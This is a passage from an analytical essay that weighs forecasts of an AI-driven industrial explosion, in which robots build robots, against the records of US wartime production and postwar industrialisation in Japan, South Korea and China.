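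Erdil can hold this view and still accept the case for explosive growth, because that case doesn't depend on a fixed supply of chips. An economy could grow 30% a year by building more chips and running more AI workers on them, but it would have to build the chips first. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

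## The AI argument: robots that build robots

AI workers that need more chips have to wait for people to build chip plants. If robots could build the plants, they could work day and night and also make more robots. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) study this feedback loop, in which automated factories and robots build more and better factories and robots. They call the paper a rough research note and published it partly to get feedback, but it has enough detail for others to check the arithmetic.

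### From managed workers to nanotechnology

Davidson and Hadshar expect AI to begin by managing people. Manual workers would wear cameras and microphones, and an AI would advise each of them in real time and reorganise whole factories. The best workers in a firm are up to twice as productive as the firm's average worker, and the best-run firms are about three times as productive as the average firm. The number of manual workers might double as AI took over office jobs. Multiplying these gives a factor of 12, which Davidson and Hadshar round to ten. They suggest in their summary of *The Industrial Explosion* that this could happen within a few years.

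A tenfold gain seems too high for people using today's equipment. In the production formula that Erdil and Besiroglu use, ten times as much labour with the same machines yields only five times the output. The best-run firms may also be ahead partly because they have better machinery, which good advice can't supply.

Robots and other machines would then replace the workers. A network of factories could make the parts for the machines that make the parts, much as in NASA's lunar design, so no single robot would need to copy itself. Many of the early robots might be humanoid because people designed today's workplaces for human bodies. Once large machines could not build any faster, manufacturers would turn to smaller and smaller ones, ending with something like Drexler's assemblers. Bacteria copy themselves faster than large animals, partly because a small object has more surface for its volume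 and can take in material more quickly.

Davidson and Hadshar expect all this to start later than the intelligence explosion and to run more slowly. AI research involves a narrower range of tasks than physical work, produces plenty of documents to learn from, and happens almost entirely on computers. A company can run millions of copies of a new model at once, but manufacturing millions of humanoid robots would take years, even with a perfect design.

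They also argue that AI technology improves faster than robots do. Chips double in performance per dollar about every two years and algorithms double in efficiency every year or less, while robots take between one and four years. Because those ranges overlap, the manufacturing delay is the better reason to expect the robot loop to be slower. The slower loop could still be more dependable. Davidson and MacAskill think the case for self-reinforcing growth is stronger in physical industry than in software, presumably because a second set of factories adds to output even without new discoveries.

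### Two estimates of the first doubling

Davidson and Hadshar estimate how long US factories would take to double if they made only more factories and machines. They compare the factories' capital with their yearly value added, meaning sales minus purchases from other firms. They give these as $5.4 billion and $2.6 billion for 2022, but must mean trillions. CEIC's *United States NIPA 2023*, which republishes Bureau of Economic Analysis data, puts manufacturing's fixed assets at $5,464.2 billion. The Economic Report of the President's *Gross domestic product (GDP) by industry* (2025) puts its value added at $2,684.5 billion.

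*time to double = 5,464 ÷ 2,684 = about 2 years*

(Davidson and Hadshar's summary table has this fraction upside down, but they calculate it correctly.) For durable goods alone, which include machinery, vehicles and electronics, the answer is 1.9 years.

They then lengthen the doubling time slightly, because complex factories often take more than a year to build. Including labour, which they put at very roughly half the cost, lengthens it further, but they expect running factories day and night to shorten it by more. Their labour figure is plausible. In the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Wages and salaries* series, manufacturing pay was $1,024 billion in 2022, or 38% of value added, and pensions and insurance would bring the share closer to half. Finally, they expect AI management to make the doubling two to four times faster, which brings it to a year or less. This last adjustment is the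 largest, and it rests on the same evidence about good workers and well-run firms as the tenfold gain.

The other estimate is based on the value of a humanoid robot's work. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot could work three times as many hours and, with AI directing it, might get twice as much done per hour, so its work would be worth $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000 to make, it would pay for itself in five months.

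However, a robot can pay for itself more easily than it can copy itself. The $100,000 covers the use of existing factories, and a fast-growing robot industry would have to build new ones. If firms normally spread the cost of a factory over ten years, but robots double in one, the factory cost per robot rises tenfold. Firms would also pay heavily to build factories in weeks instead of the usual one or two years, if they could. Davidson and Hadshar think these problems largely disappear at a doubling time of two years. (They say a robot produces six times as much in two years as in five months. The correct figure is 4.8, but the error matters little because factories are only part of a robot's cost.) Cheap AI engineers might halve the cost of making each robot, which would bring this estimate to about a year as well.

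Davidson and Hadshar rightly give the second method less weight, because a robot's earnings depend on human wages, which would fall as robots became common. After allowing for real-world conditions, they conclude that the first doublings would probably take "a few years", which is less definite than the two results suggest. They note that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have all doubled about every two years when demand was strong.

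### Where the speed comes from

The capital growth formula (share of output reinvested × output per unit of capital − depreciation) shows why these times are so much shorter than Britain's. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* (Binder, 2026) gives typical depreciation as 10–20% a year for equipment and 2–4% for buildings, so the table uses an assumed rate of 8% for modern factories. The British figures are Allen's, rounded.

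| | Share reinvested | Yearly output ÷ capital | Wear | Growth of capital | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, early 1800s | 8% | 0.50 | 2.4% | 1.6% | 44 years |
| Britain, had it reinvested everything | 100% | 0.50 | 2.4% | 48% | 1.5 years |
| US manufacturing in 2022, reinvesting everything | 100% | 0.49 | 8% | 41% | 1.7 years |
| The same, if AI doubled its output | 100% | 0.98 | 8% | 90% | 0.8 years |

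(The third row gives less than the two years above because new machines start helping straight away, which more than makes up for wear.)

By this measure, American factories produce no more per dollar of capital than the British economy did per pound. Reinvesting everything explains the whole gap between the first and third rows. More productive capital contributes only if AI doubles or quadruples what factories can make. The comparison is rough because it sets one sector against a whole economy. If we count houses, livestock and stocks of goods, British capital was worth four years' output, and modern factories look about twice as productive. Reinvestment would still matter far more, since raising it from 8% to 100% multiplies it by more than twelve.

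Britain couldn't do this because workers had to eat and extra machines needed extra workers. The US isn't close either. It consumes about four-fifths of what it produces, according to Binder, and most of the rest replaces worn-out capital. So the argument depends much less on how remarkable the robots are than on whether they can replace people at every step.

Manufacturing can't double by itself, though, because it needs mines, power stations and roads. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Current-Cost Net Stock of Fixed Assets* values all private business capital at $33.7 trillion in 2022, about six times what manufacturers own. At their 2022 output, manufacturers would need more than twelve years to produce that much.

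Binder handles this better by using input-output tables, which record what each of 398 US industries buys from the others. Binder adds the equipment each industry needs, then looks for the mix of industries in which all of them can grow at the same rate, with every dollar reinvested. With robots, delays and costlier mining included, that economy would double in 1.2 years if factories ran as hard as they could in a national emergency, and in nine months if they never stopped. If people consumed a moderate share of output, the doubling times would be 2.2 and 1.2 years.

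The close match with Davidson and Hadshar is weaker confirmation than it looks, because they credit Binder and a colleague with suggesting the capital calculation to them. Binder also describes an economy that has already been transformed, full of foundries and machine shops, while the actual US economy is full of hospitals, offices and restaurants. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double the first time and two years the next.

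### Would the doublings get shorter?

Davidson and Hadshar expect robot growth to accelerate because costs usually fall as an industry gains experience. If a robot takes half as much work to make, the same factories can make twice as many. In the studies they collect, halving costs takes 1 to 2.5 doublings of cumulative production in hardware industries and 2 to 10 in energy. They use a range of 1 to 5 doublings for robots.

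Suppose the figure is three and the first doubling takes a year. The first three doublings then take three years, the next three take 18 months, and the next three take nine months. If this continued, the number of robots would become infinite within six years, so some physical limit would have to stop it.

There is reason to expect a much weaker effect. Binder finds that even free robots and computing would speed up growth only slightly, because the economy would still have to reproduce its steel mills, power stations and buildings. For growth to speed up more, those would have to get cheaper too, and energy costs fall relatively slowly as production grows. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that this could limit the effect.

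It is also unclear how much of the saving comes from experience. In 2013, Béla Nagy and colleagues, whose data Davidson and Hadshar use for several industries, found that the passage of time predicted falling costs almost as well as cumulative production did. If part of the saving came from research elsewhere, an industry that fitted twenty years of production into five would get less than twenty years of savings. The figure of three doublings comes from a study of the whole economy that counted research spending instead of units produced, so it applies to robots only if research on them doubles whenever their number does.

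A more modest acceleration is possible without learning. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, Binder lets the robot economy put up cheaper, shorter-lived buildings, use more labour-intensive methods, and choose the cheapest way of making each product from any US input-output table since 1947. Doubling times fall to between four and eight months. People have already used all these methods, so this estimate is better supported than one based on an experience curve, though construction delays matter more when everything else is this fast.

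### Fruit flies and rats

Davidson and Hadshar use animals to estimate the fastest possible doubling time, since a replicator that rebuilds an economy would presumably need something like a brain. A fruit fly becomes an adult in seven days in warm conditions and can lay up to 100 eggs a day. Two flies could become about 200 in eight days, doubling every 1.2 days. Rats, which are stronger and cleverer, double in about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar therefore treat doubling in days or weeks as the upper limit on speed.

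An animal can show that a speed is possible without ruling out faster ones. The flies are imperfect proof even of possibility, because they eat sugars and proteins that other organisms have already made. In NASA's terms, they need many "vitamins". Duckweed is a better precedent in this respect, because it can double in about two days using little more than light, water and dissolved minerals. However, it has no brain and makes nothing as hard as steel.

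Energy limits how fast an economy could grow with today's kind of machinery. A solar panel takes very roughly a year to generate as much energy as it took to make. An economy running on solar panels couldn't double in a week, however fast its robots worked, unless the panels took far less energy to make.

Davidson and Hadshar also calculate whether robots could reach these speeds before there were as many of them as the Earth could support. They assume that robots could use 5% of the sunlight reaching the Earth, which is about 500 times humanity's present energy use. At 100 watts each, about what a human body uses, that would support 100 trillion robots, a billion times the number of humanoids made by 2025. Applying the experience curves to that increase gives doubling times of a few days, a few hours or less than a second, depending on how fast costs fall.

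The last answer is absurd and shows how far the calculation extrapolates the curves. The slowest answer also depends on the starting point. It goes from about six days to nearly three weeks if the calculation uses Binder's assumption that a robot draws about 1,000 watts and starts with the more than four million industrial robots that already exist. That is still extremely fast, but it assumes that costs keep falling through a millionfold expansion.

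### What could hold it back

Most factories take one to two years to build, though Tesla finished its Shanghai car plant in 168 days. Binder's estimate of 1.2 years already includes an average delay of six months for buildings. Inflation-adjusted yearly spending on American factory buildings rose 2.2-fold between 2021 and 2024, helped by large government subsidies, and then fell by 7.7% in 2025, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Real Private Fixed Investment* figures. Human builders can therefore double their pace within three years, but a robot economy would have to double it almost every year.

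Critics worry more about raw materials. Mined copper ore contained about 2% copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5% now. Binder estimates that a tenfold larger economy would lower this to about 0.15% and make copper mining more than three times as capital-intensive. Growth would barely slow, because mining is a small part of output and aluminium can replace copper in most wiring. In a comment on *The Industrial Explosion*, a co-author adds that raw materials have never been the bottleneck on growth, so sceptics should explain why they would become one now.

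One answer is that faster growth would leave less time to expand the supply of materials. Earlier economies had decades to find new deposits and substitutes, and a new copper mine commonly takes more than ten years to go from discovery to production. Robots could dig and build faster, but we can't tell from the historical record whether supply can double every year.

Oil is a harder case. Binder thinks building an economy four times as large would use up most of the remaining oil. An economy that switched to solar, batteries and nuclear power would take closer to two years to double. A reader objected that Binder's four hours of battery storage were nowhere near enough for reliable solar power, and Binder agreed.

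Another reader expected advanced chips to be the main bottleneck, if not at the first doubling then perhaps by the fourth. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, and that the industry could start more plants at once to make up for long lead times. But Binder had not studied chips in detail and conceded that the problem might be hidden inside a larger sector of the tables.

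The same could be true of spare parts. A listener to Davidson and MacAskill's podcast argued that tooling and supply chains have always held manufacturers back more than design has. The tables record average purchases, but a plant that lacks one precision bearing may stand idle even if the country has plenty. Binder's calculation also leaves out foreign trade, which raises the closure problem again because it assumes that American industry could make the parts it now imports.

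Binder accepts that permits and other regulations would slow the build-out but doubts they could stop it, because robot factories would move to whichever state or country allowed them, and governments elsewhere would fear falling behind. This argument is more convincing for factories than for mines or power lines, which can't move to a more permissive jurisdiction.

One reader asked Binder about demand for all this output, writing, "who is buying a car every other day?" Others answered that governments could always find a use for more factories in an arms race. Binder adds that competition would push owners to reinvest. If two countries started out equal, with economies able to double about every ten months, after two years the one that reinvested everything would have about twice the output of the one that reinvested half. Ordinary demand wouldn't run out quickly either, because giving everyone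 the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. But the input-output tables don't show whether people could pay for it if robots had taken their jobs.

A reader who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, thought the analysis showed that an industrial explosion was possible but did very little to establish how likely it was. The criticism is fair, since Binder starts by assuming that machines can do all the work.

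### Robots in 2026

Machines can't yet do all the work, but they are improving. According to Binder, robots trained on recordings of people operating machines by remote control can now use ordinary cameras and simple grippers to fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes. Whole jobs are harder than single tasks. A robot that got each step right 96% of the time would complete a 50-step job only about 13% of the time, unless it could correct its own mistakes.

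General-purpose language models already run robot arms, fly drones and program robot dogs. This fits Binder's view that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot, though keeping a factory running without people would be much harder.

The number of robots is growing much more slowly than the estimates require. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots at work in 2024, 9% more than a year earlier, a rate that would double the total in about eight years. Most are arms that repeat programmed movements. Davidson and Hadshar found that companies had made fewer than 100,000 humanoids in total by 2025, even counting small companion robots.

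Manufacturers plan to make far more humanoid robots. The Chinese company Unitree already sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500, and Tesla hopes to sell its full-size Optimus for under $20,000. In January 2026 Tesla said it would convert the California production line for two of its car models to make Optimus, with a long-term goal of a million robots a year. Converting a factory avoids much of the construction delay, but only while suitable factories remain. Elon Musk said at the time that Optimus was still in research and development and wasn't yet doing a significant amount of work in Tesla's own factories.

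## Wartime production: the United States, 1940 to 1945

The American car industry's wartime conversion is a famous precedent for Tesla's plan to make robots on a former car line. In February 1942 the industry stopped making civilian cars and switched to tanks, trucks, engines and aircraft. By 1944 the country was making sixteen times as many military aircraft a year as in 1940. People who expect a rapid build-up of robots often cite this record.

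The aircraft figures below come from *Aircraft and Equipment*, a chapter of the Army Air Forces' statistical digest, and the ship figures come from the United States Maritime Commission's *Report to Congress for the Period Ended June 30 1945* (1946). Liberty ships were plain cargo ships of a single design. The rubber figures are approximate, and a "unit" of penicillin is a measure of its strength.

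| Year | Military aircraft | Liberty ships | All Maritime Commission ships (million tons) | Synthetic rubber (thousand tons) | Penicillin (billion units) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 6,028 | 0 | 0.6 | 3 | – |
| 1941 | 19,445 | 2 | 1.2 | 8 | – |
| 1942 | 47,675 | 542 | 8.1 | 22 | – |
| 1943 | 85,433 | 1,232 | 19.3 | 230 | 21 |
| 1944 | 95,272 | 727 | 16.3 | 760 | 1,663 |
| 1945 | 45,377 (to August) | 84 (to June) | 7.0 (to June) | 820 | 6,800 |

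These are the average doubling times while each series was growing. The aircraft weights are from *The Production Record*, a chapter of the Air Forces' official history.

| Series | Growth in yearly output | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft by number, 1940–44 | 16-fold | 12 months |
| Aircraft by weight, 1940–44 | 45-fold | 9 months |
| Liberty ships, 1942–43 | 2.3-fold | 10 months |
| All Commission ships by tonnage, 1940–43 | 30-fold | 7 months |
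| Synthetic rubber, 1941–44 | about 90-fold | 5½ months |
| Penicillin, 1943–45 | about 320-fold | 3 months |

The fastest-growing series started from almost nothing. In March 1942, treating a single patient took about half of the country's penicillin. Growth in the longer aircraft series slowed as production rose. Its doubling time was about seven months between 1940 and 1941, nine months the next year, fourteen the year after, and more than six years between 1943 and 1944. Growth slowed partly because the government had begun to get what it wanted, so the slowdown doesn't prove that the factories could do no more. But it is the opposite of the accelerating growth that Davidson and Hadshar expect from robots.

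Penicillin is the closest of these products to a self-copying machine, because the mould that makes it reproduces itself. At first the mould grew well only on the surface of shallow liquid, so researchers used rows of bottles and pans. A government laboratory in Peoria, Illinois, raised yields many times over by feeding the mould a waste product of starch-making, and found a more productive strain on a rotting melon. Companies then learned to grow the mould in deep tanks, and in March 1944 Pfizer opened a large plant in a former ice factory in Brooklyn. Low yields and a shortage of suitable tanks had limited production, rather than how fast the mould could multiply.

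### Where the extra production came from

*Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki, 2023) reports that President Roosevelt called for 50,000 planes in May 1940, and that the economists Robert Nathan and Simon Kuznets thought this was beyond the country's capacity. American factories made nearly twice that number in 1944 alone.

The government took most of the risk. Under the usual aircraft contract, it repaid a firm's audited costs and added a fixed fee for each plane. It also paid for many of the new factories. Field (2025) estimates in *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War* that government-owned plant was equal to about 50% of the privately owned capital stock in manufacturing by 1944, up from 8% in 1941.

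The Depression had left workers and machines idle. Rockoff (2025) reports in *Reflections on Alexander Field's The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization* that unemployment fell from 10.9% in May 1940 to 1.5% by August 1945. This idle capacity explains only part of the wartime expansion, because the economy was already close to full employment when the US entered the war in December 1941. Yearly aircraft output then rose almost fivefold while the armed forces took more than ten million people. After 1941, the war effort had to rely mostly on workers and materials diverted from other uses, people who had not been working for pay, and longer hours.

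Rationing freed some of those resources. Americans couldn't buy a new car and could get only limited petrol and tyres. Even so, total consumption, adjusted for inflation, was higher in every year of the war than in 1940, though Rockoff warns that price figures are unreliable when so many goods are missing from the shops.

Standard designs mattered at least as much. Before the war, an order for fifty planes counted as large, and skilled mechanics assembled each plane individually, adjusting the parts as they went. William Fairbairn described Manchester's machine shops as they were in 1814 in much the same way. Mass production needed a fixed design, but pilots in the desert and the Arctic needed different equipment. The Air Forces therefore let factories keep making a basic model and had the finished planes altered at separate modification centres, which employed more than 45,000 people at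 their peak. As a result, production counts included planes that were not yet ready for combat.

Shipyards gained even more from standardisation. The first two Liberty ships took about 35 weeks each. The average fell to 122 days by June 1942, 55 by December 1942 and 39 in December 1943. Workers welded large sections together elsewhere in the yard, and cranes lifted them into place on the berth. Halving the time a ship spends on the berth doubles the number of ships a yard can launch from the same berths.

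Aircraft makers faced one shortage after another. They were short of machine tools until the end of 1942. A plant in Omaha that should have been fully equipped by January of that year had only half its tools. Aluminium was scarce until the summer of 1943, and after that firms worried about skilled labour. Managers were scarce too. The five leading airframe companies employed an average of 3,500 people each at the end of 1938 and more than 100,000 five years later. In March 1943 the head of the Aircraft Production Board blamed delays on poor management, while the Air Forces blamed a lack of materials.

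The United States took four years to build a synthetic rubber industry from near zero, even though the chemistry was known and public funding was enormous (Denain and Rivière, 2026, *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*). After Japan cut off most of the natural rubber supply in early 1942, the government chose a material that German chemists had developed in the late 1920s and an American oil company had already licensed.

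### Willow Run

In January 1941 Charles Sorensen, Ford's head of production, visited the San Diego factory where Consolidated Aircraft was building B-24 bombers largely by hand. He thought Ford could make one every hour. That spring Ford began work on a huge government-funded plant at Willow Run, outside Detroit.

Ford planned to stamp out aircraft parts with hard steel dies, as it did for cars. Steel dies last for long production runs, but they are slow to make and expensive to alter, and the Army kept changing the bomber. The Willow Run plant was also in farming country with little housing nearby, so workers had to drive long distances on rationed petrol and tyres, and many soon quit. Ford needed more help from the aircraft industry than it had expected.

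These are the numbers of complete B-24s that the Air Forces accepted from the two plants:

| Plant | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 | 1945 | Total, including 1940 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consolidated, San Diego | 169 | 1,123 | 2,345 | 2,450 | 631 | 6,725 |
| Ford, Willow Run | 0 | 24 | 1,291 | 3,991 | 1,486 | 6,792 |

At its peak in 1944, Willow Run came close to the bomber an hour that Sorensen had planned. Over the whole war, it made only about 1% more complete bombers than the plant whose methods had looked old-fashioned, although Ford also supplied other factories with kits of parts. Getting from Sorensen's plan to full production took about three years. By then American mobilisation as a whole had passed its peak, which Field dates to November 1943.

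Willow Run took Ford three years, even though Ford was an experienced mass producer with an existing design and almost unlimited public money. This suggests that converting car factories to make robots could also take years, although Willow Run was a new building rather than a conversion.

### Did the builders learn?

After the war, economists used these production records to study learning by doing, the effect behind the experience curves that Davidson and Hadshar apply to robots. Some of the best-known evidence came from Allan Searle, who found in 1945 that each time a shipyard's total production of Liberty ships doubled, the labour needed per ship fell by 12–24%. With a 20% fall per doubling, the eighth ship takes about half as many hours as the first (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51).

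Thompson (1997), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, examined the records of Calship, a Los Angeles yard that built 336 Liberty ships. The first took 273 days and 1.7 million hours of labour, and the last took 48 days and 475,000 hours. Earlier studies had measured a yard's equipment by its number of berths, which barely changed. But the first two rounds of spending at Calship, which paid for most of the berths, made up only about a third of its investment. Later rounds bought bigger cranes, welding equipment and space for prefabrication. Total output rose alongside this investment, so a study that left out the equipment would wrongly attribute the equipment's effect to experience.

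Quality also fell. More than a tenth of the Liberty fleet developed fractures, some of them disastrous, and ships built with fewer hours of labour were more likely to crack. In the working paper, Thompson concluded that these and other changes explained almost all of the gain, leaving very little due to learning. The published version, Thompson (2001), more cautiously concludes that estimates of learning depend on how one counts capital, and that lower quality accounts for part of the gain.

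It is also unclear whether experience raised productivity or productive plants simply received more orders. If the military gives more orders to the plants that are improving fastest, those plants will have both the most experience and the highest productivity, even if experience has no effect. Ilzetzki avoids this problem by using changes in strategy. When commanders wanted more bombers and fewer fighters, orders rose at bomber plants for reasons that had little to do with each plant's efficiency. An extra 1% of demand raised a typical plant's productivity by about a third of a percent. The effect was 60–100% larger in plants that were already working close to capacity. Those plants also gave more work to subcontractors, were better at keeping absenteeism down, and seem to have adopted assembly lines sooner. So the plants improved mainly because managers under pressure changed how the work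 was done.

Yet productivity in manufacturing as a whole seems to have fallen. Field (2023), in *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*, estimates that total factor productivity dropped by 3.7% a year from 1941 to 1944, or about a tenth altogether. Field attributes this to factories repeatedly having to switch products. Suppose a plant gets better at making B-24s, then stops, changes its tools and starts on the B-29, which cost about three times as much. Costs fall throughout each production run, but the plant may still be less efficient at the end than at the beginning, unless one B-29 was worth three B-24s. Shortages and hoarding lowered productivity further, because work stopped whenever a part was missing.

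Because the government was the only buyer of bombers, nobody can settle how many B-24s a B-29 was worth. Munitions made up about 40% of manufacturing output in 1944, so such pricing problems make Field's yearly wartime productivity figures uncertain, and the economist Robert Gordon remains unconvinced by them. The comparison of 1941 with 1948, both years when factories made mostly civilian goods, is more reliable, and it also shows manufacturing productivity falling, by 1.4% a year.

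I think Ilzetzki and Field can both be right, because Ilzetzki follows individual production lines while Field includes the losses from switching between them. Robot makers who settle on one design could expect gains like those at the aircraft plants. If they have to replace the design every year, as seems likely while the technology is young, they will also have to retool often.

### Redirection and growth

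The whole economy grew far more slowly than its munitions factories. According to official figures, real GDP rose about 77% from 1940 to 1944, a rate that would double it in just under five years. Manufacturing capital grew more slowly still. If privately owned plant stayed about level, Field's figures for government plant imply that the total grew by 39% between 1941 and 1944, doubling in a little over six years.

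Growth of 77% in four years, or about 15% a year, is still remarkable for a rich country and well above what Moll and Imas expect from AI. But the US started with high unemployment, and the figure depends on how one values weapons that nobody sold on an open market. During the war, government statisticians assumed that munitions prices were flat.

Most of the increase in war production came from redirecting the economy. According to Ilzetzki, government purchases rose from 9% of GDP at the start of the war to 44% in 1945. The larger share alone would have multiplied purchases almost fivefold, while GDP growth alone would have less than doubled them. An economy can make this kind of shift only once, because from 44% the share could not do much more than double even if people consumed nothing.

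Aircraft makers could expand their factories quickly because, like cotton mills in the 1780s, they drew on a much larger economy. The floor space they and their subcontractors used grew perhaps twelvefold from 1940 to 1944, doubling about every 13 months, which is close to the doubling times proposed for robot factories. But other industries made the steel, aluminium and machine tools, and the aircraft plants didn't produce more aircraft plants, so they were very far from what NASA's lunar study calls closure.

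The war is therefore good evidence about how fast a rich country can turn existing industry to products it already knows how to make. It says little about how fast the capital stock can grow once there is nothing left to redirect, or how long it takes to invent the product. (The atomic bomb is a better case for invention.)

### How AI forecasters use the war

AI 2027, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and several co-authors, draws on wartime mobilisation. In the summer of 2027, the White House makes contingency plans to use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law modelled on wartime powers, to give smaller AI companies' data centres to the leading one. The leader's share of the world's computing power would rise from 20% to 50%. This is a close parallel because the chips already exist and would only need to be transferred.

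Later in the scenario, superintelligent AI converts car factories to make robots. The scenario compares this to the wartime conversion of car plants, but projects that it would go faster, reaching a million robots a month after about a year. A year's output at that rate would be 750 times the 16,000 humanoids that Denain and Rivière estimate companies made in 2025, though the scenario's robots needn't all be humanoid.

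If a robot weighs 70 kilograms, twelve million of them weigh less than 1% of the cars the world makes in a year, but robots need parts that cars don't. Denain and Rivière calculate that the world's present output of precision gearboxes would be enough for only about 500,000 humanoids a year. The Maritime Commission had a similar problem in 1942, when a shortage of turbine-making capacity held up its faster ships. Liberty ships avoided the problem by using an old-fashioned piston engine that many more firms could make. Robot makers might find a similar way around the gearbox shortage, perhaps by accepting clumsier hands.

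Benjamin Todd estimates in *How quickly could robots scale up* that converted car factories might make a billion robots a year in under five years. One commenter reached the same total by assuming tenfold growth every year from 10,000, because production of combat aircraft had risen about tenfold in one or two years early in the war. Aircraft production actually rose about eightfold in two years, from 3,000 in 1940 to 24,900 in 1942, and growth slowed after that. Todd conceded that the wartime factories "didn't quite achieve" tenfold annual growth for five years, but this understates the gap, since such growth would multiply output 100,000 times. Another reader had suggested that batteries for a billion robots a year would take ten times the world's current lithium production.

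Denain and Rivière make the most careful use of the precedent. They leave out robots building robots and assume that people run everything. They compare production growth before and after a sudden rise in demand. American fighter output, for example, grew 1.25-fold a year before the rise and 2.8-fold a year after it, so the yearly multiplier increased by a factor of 2.2. They apply increases of 1.4 to 2.2 times to today's growth rates for robots. By this method, if demand surged at the end of 2027, companies would be making 10–30 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030.

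I think this method is too generous for a product that is already growing quickly. Humanoid output would have to grow by a factor of up to five and a half each year for three years, faster than anything in Denain and Rivière's table of historical cases. If it instead grew fourteenfold over three years, as aircraft output did between 1940 and 1943, their starting point of 200,000 robots a year would become 2.8 million. That is within the 1.5–3 million they consider clearly achievable when they look at factories and parts directly.

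AI could still improve on the wartime record by supplying managers. According to a study cited in *The Production Record*, the time needed to build up management was "one of the principal factors limiting the speed" of aircraft expansion. Copies of a capable AI manager would shorten that delay. An AI might also have noticed sooner that the Omaha plant would lack half its machine tools, though someone would still have had to make them.

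## Fast industrialisation by copying: Japan, South Korea and China

American war production grew so quickly because the country already had an industrial economy to redirect. After the war, Japan rebuilt much of its industry, while South Korea and China built most of theirs for the first time. All three could copy machines and methods that richer countries had already developed, and their output doubled in about eight years, compared with forty in Britain.

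The figures below for the Asian countries come from the Penn World Table, an international database of national accounts, and are republished by FRED, the data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. The output figures are in *Real GDP at Constant National Prices for Japan*, *Real GDP at Constant National Prices for Republic of Korea* and *Output-side Real GDP at chained Purchasing Power Parities for China*. The investment shares are in *Share of Gross Capital Formation at Current Purchasing Power Parities for Japan* and the matching tables for South Korea and China.

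| | Period | Yearly growth of output | Doubling time | Investment share, start and end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 1760–1856 | 1.6% | 43 years | 6% and 10% |
| Japan | 1950–1973 | 9.0% | 8.1 years | 14% and 40% |
| South Korea | 1965–1995 | 9.6% | 7.6 years | 15% and 48% |
| China, official figures | 1980–2010 | 9.6% | 7.6 years | 35% and 46% |
| China, adjusted figures | 1980–2010 | 7.1% | 10.2 years | – |

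Part of Japan's early growth was recovery from the war, since the country had already been building its own aircraft carriers in the 1920s. China has two rows because many economists doubt its official statistics. The lower figures come from an older version of the database, in FRED's *Real GDP at Constant National Prices for China*. Over thirty years, China's output grew eightfold by the lower figures and fifteenfold by the higher ones. Even by the lower figures, it grew more than four times as fast as Britain's.

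### What the latecomers could skip

James Watt had to wait for someone to invent a way to bore an accurate cylinder, but a Korean manufacturer in 1970 could order a boring machine from abroad and often hire a foreign engineer to explain it.

Foreign customers helped to pay for the machines. In *The spread of modern manufacturing to the poor periphery*, an extract published by Equitable Growth, Kevin O'Rourke and Jeffrey Williamson explain that countries with plenty of workers and few natural resources could start by making and exporting labour-intensive goods. Exports let factories produce far more than customers at home could buy, as they had in the British cotton industry.

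Between 1966 and 1990, South Korea's workforce grew by 2.8% a year, but its workforce outside farming grew by 5.4%, according to Alwyn Young's *The Tyranny of Numbers* (1994). The share of workers with at least some secondary education rose from 27% to 75%. Factory owners who bought more machines could therefore find people to run them, which postponed the diminishing returns that held back investment in Britain.

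The designs were already available in the 1950s, but they did not automatically bring fast industrialisation. South Korea's capital stock was slightly smaller in 1962 than in 1953, according to FRED's *Capital Stock at Constant National Prices for Republic of Korea*. The country invested about 12% of its output in 1962, and investment at around that level had only replaced what wore out. The share reached 25% by 1970 and kept rising. From 1965 to 1995 the capital stock grew by 10.3% a year, doubling about every seven years.

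### A steelworks in 39 months

South Korea made about half a million tonnes of steel in 1970. It had little iron ore or coking coal, and Western lenders had refused to finance a large steelworks because they doubted it could be profitable. The government turned to Japan, which provided money as part of a settlement over its colonial rule. Japanese steelmakers helped plan the plant and trained Korean workers in their own mills.

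The state-owned company now called POSCO built the first stage of its steelworks at Pohang, on South Korea's east coast, in 39 months. It opened in July 1973 and could make about a million tonnes of steel a year. By 1983, after several expansions, the works could make about nine million, its capacity having doubled roughly every three years. Its furnaces blew pure oxygen through molten iron, a process that an Austrian company had commercialised in the early 1950s and Japanese steelmakers had since licensed.

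National steel output grew more slowly as it got larger:

| Year | Steel output (million tonnes) | Doubling time over the previous decade |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 0.5 | – |
| 1980 | 8.6 | 2.4 years |
| 1990 | 23.1 | 7 years |
| 2000 | 43.1 | 11 years |

Even in the fastest decade, the Korean steel industry relied on foreign inputs rather than reproducing itself. It imported its ore and coal, and foreign firms supplied most of its early equipment. Steel could outgrow the Korean economy because it drew on a much larger world economy.

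POSCO moved more slowly when it had less to copy. It had built its first steelworks from a known design in just over three years. In 1992 it began to develop a new way of making iron that used cheaper ore and coal without the usual preparation. The first full commercial plant to use the process opened fifteen years later, in 2007, with a capacity of 1.5 million tonnes a year, a scale similar to that of the first steelworks.

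### Capital and labour, or better methods?

Economists have argued since the 1990s over whether East Asia's growth came mostly from added capital and labour or from higher productivity. If it came mostly from capital and labour, these countries had found a way to build up equipment and industrial workforces faster than Britain did. Borrowed techniques would explain more of the speed if the growth came from productivity.

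Young set out to measure this in a paper that its own introduction calls "fairly boring and tedious". Young counted machines, buildings and workers as carefully as the records allowed, and adjusted the labour figures for age, sex, education and hours. These are the results, in per cent a year:

| Economy | Output | Capital | Labour | Total factor productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong, 1966–91 | 7.3 | 8.0 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
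| Singapore, 1966–90 | 8.5 | 11.5 | 5.7 | −0.3 |
| South Korea, 1966–90, excluding farming | 10.4 | 13.7 | 6.4 | 1.6 |
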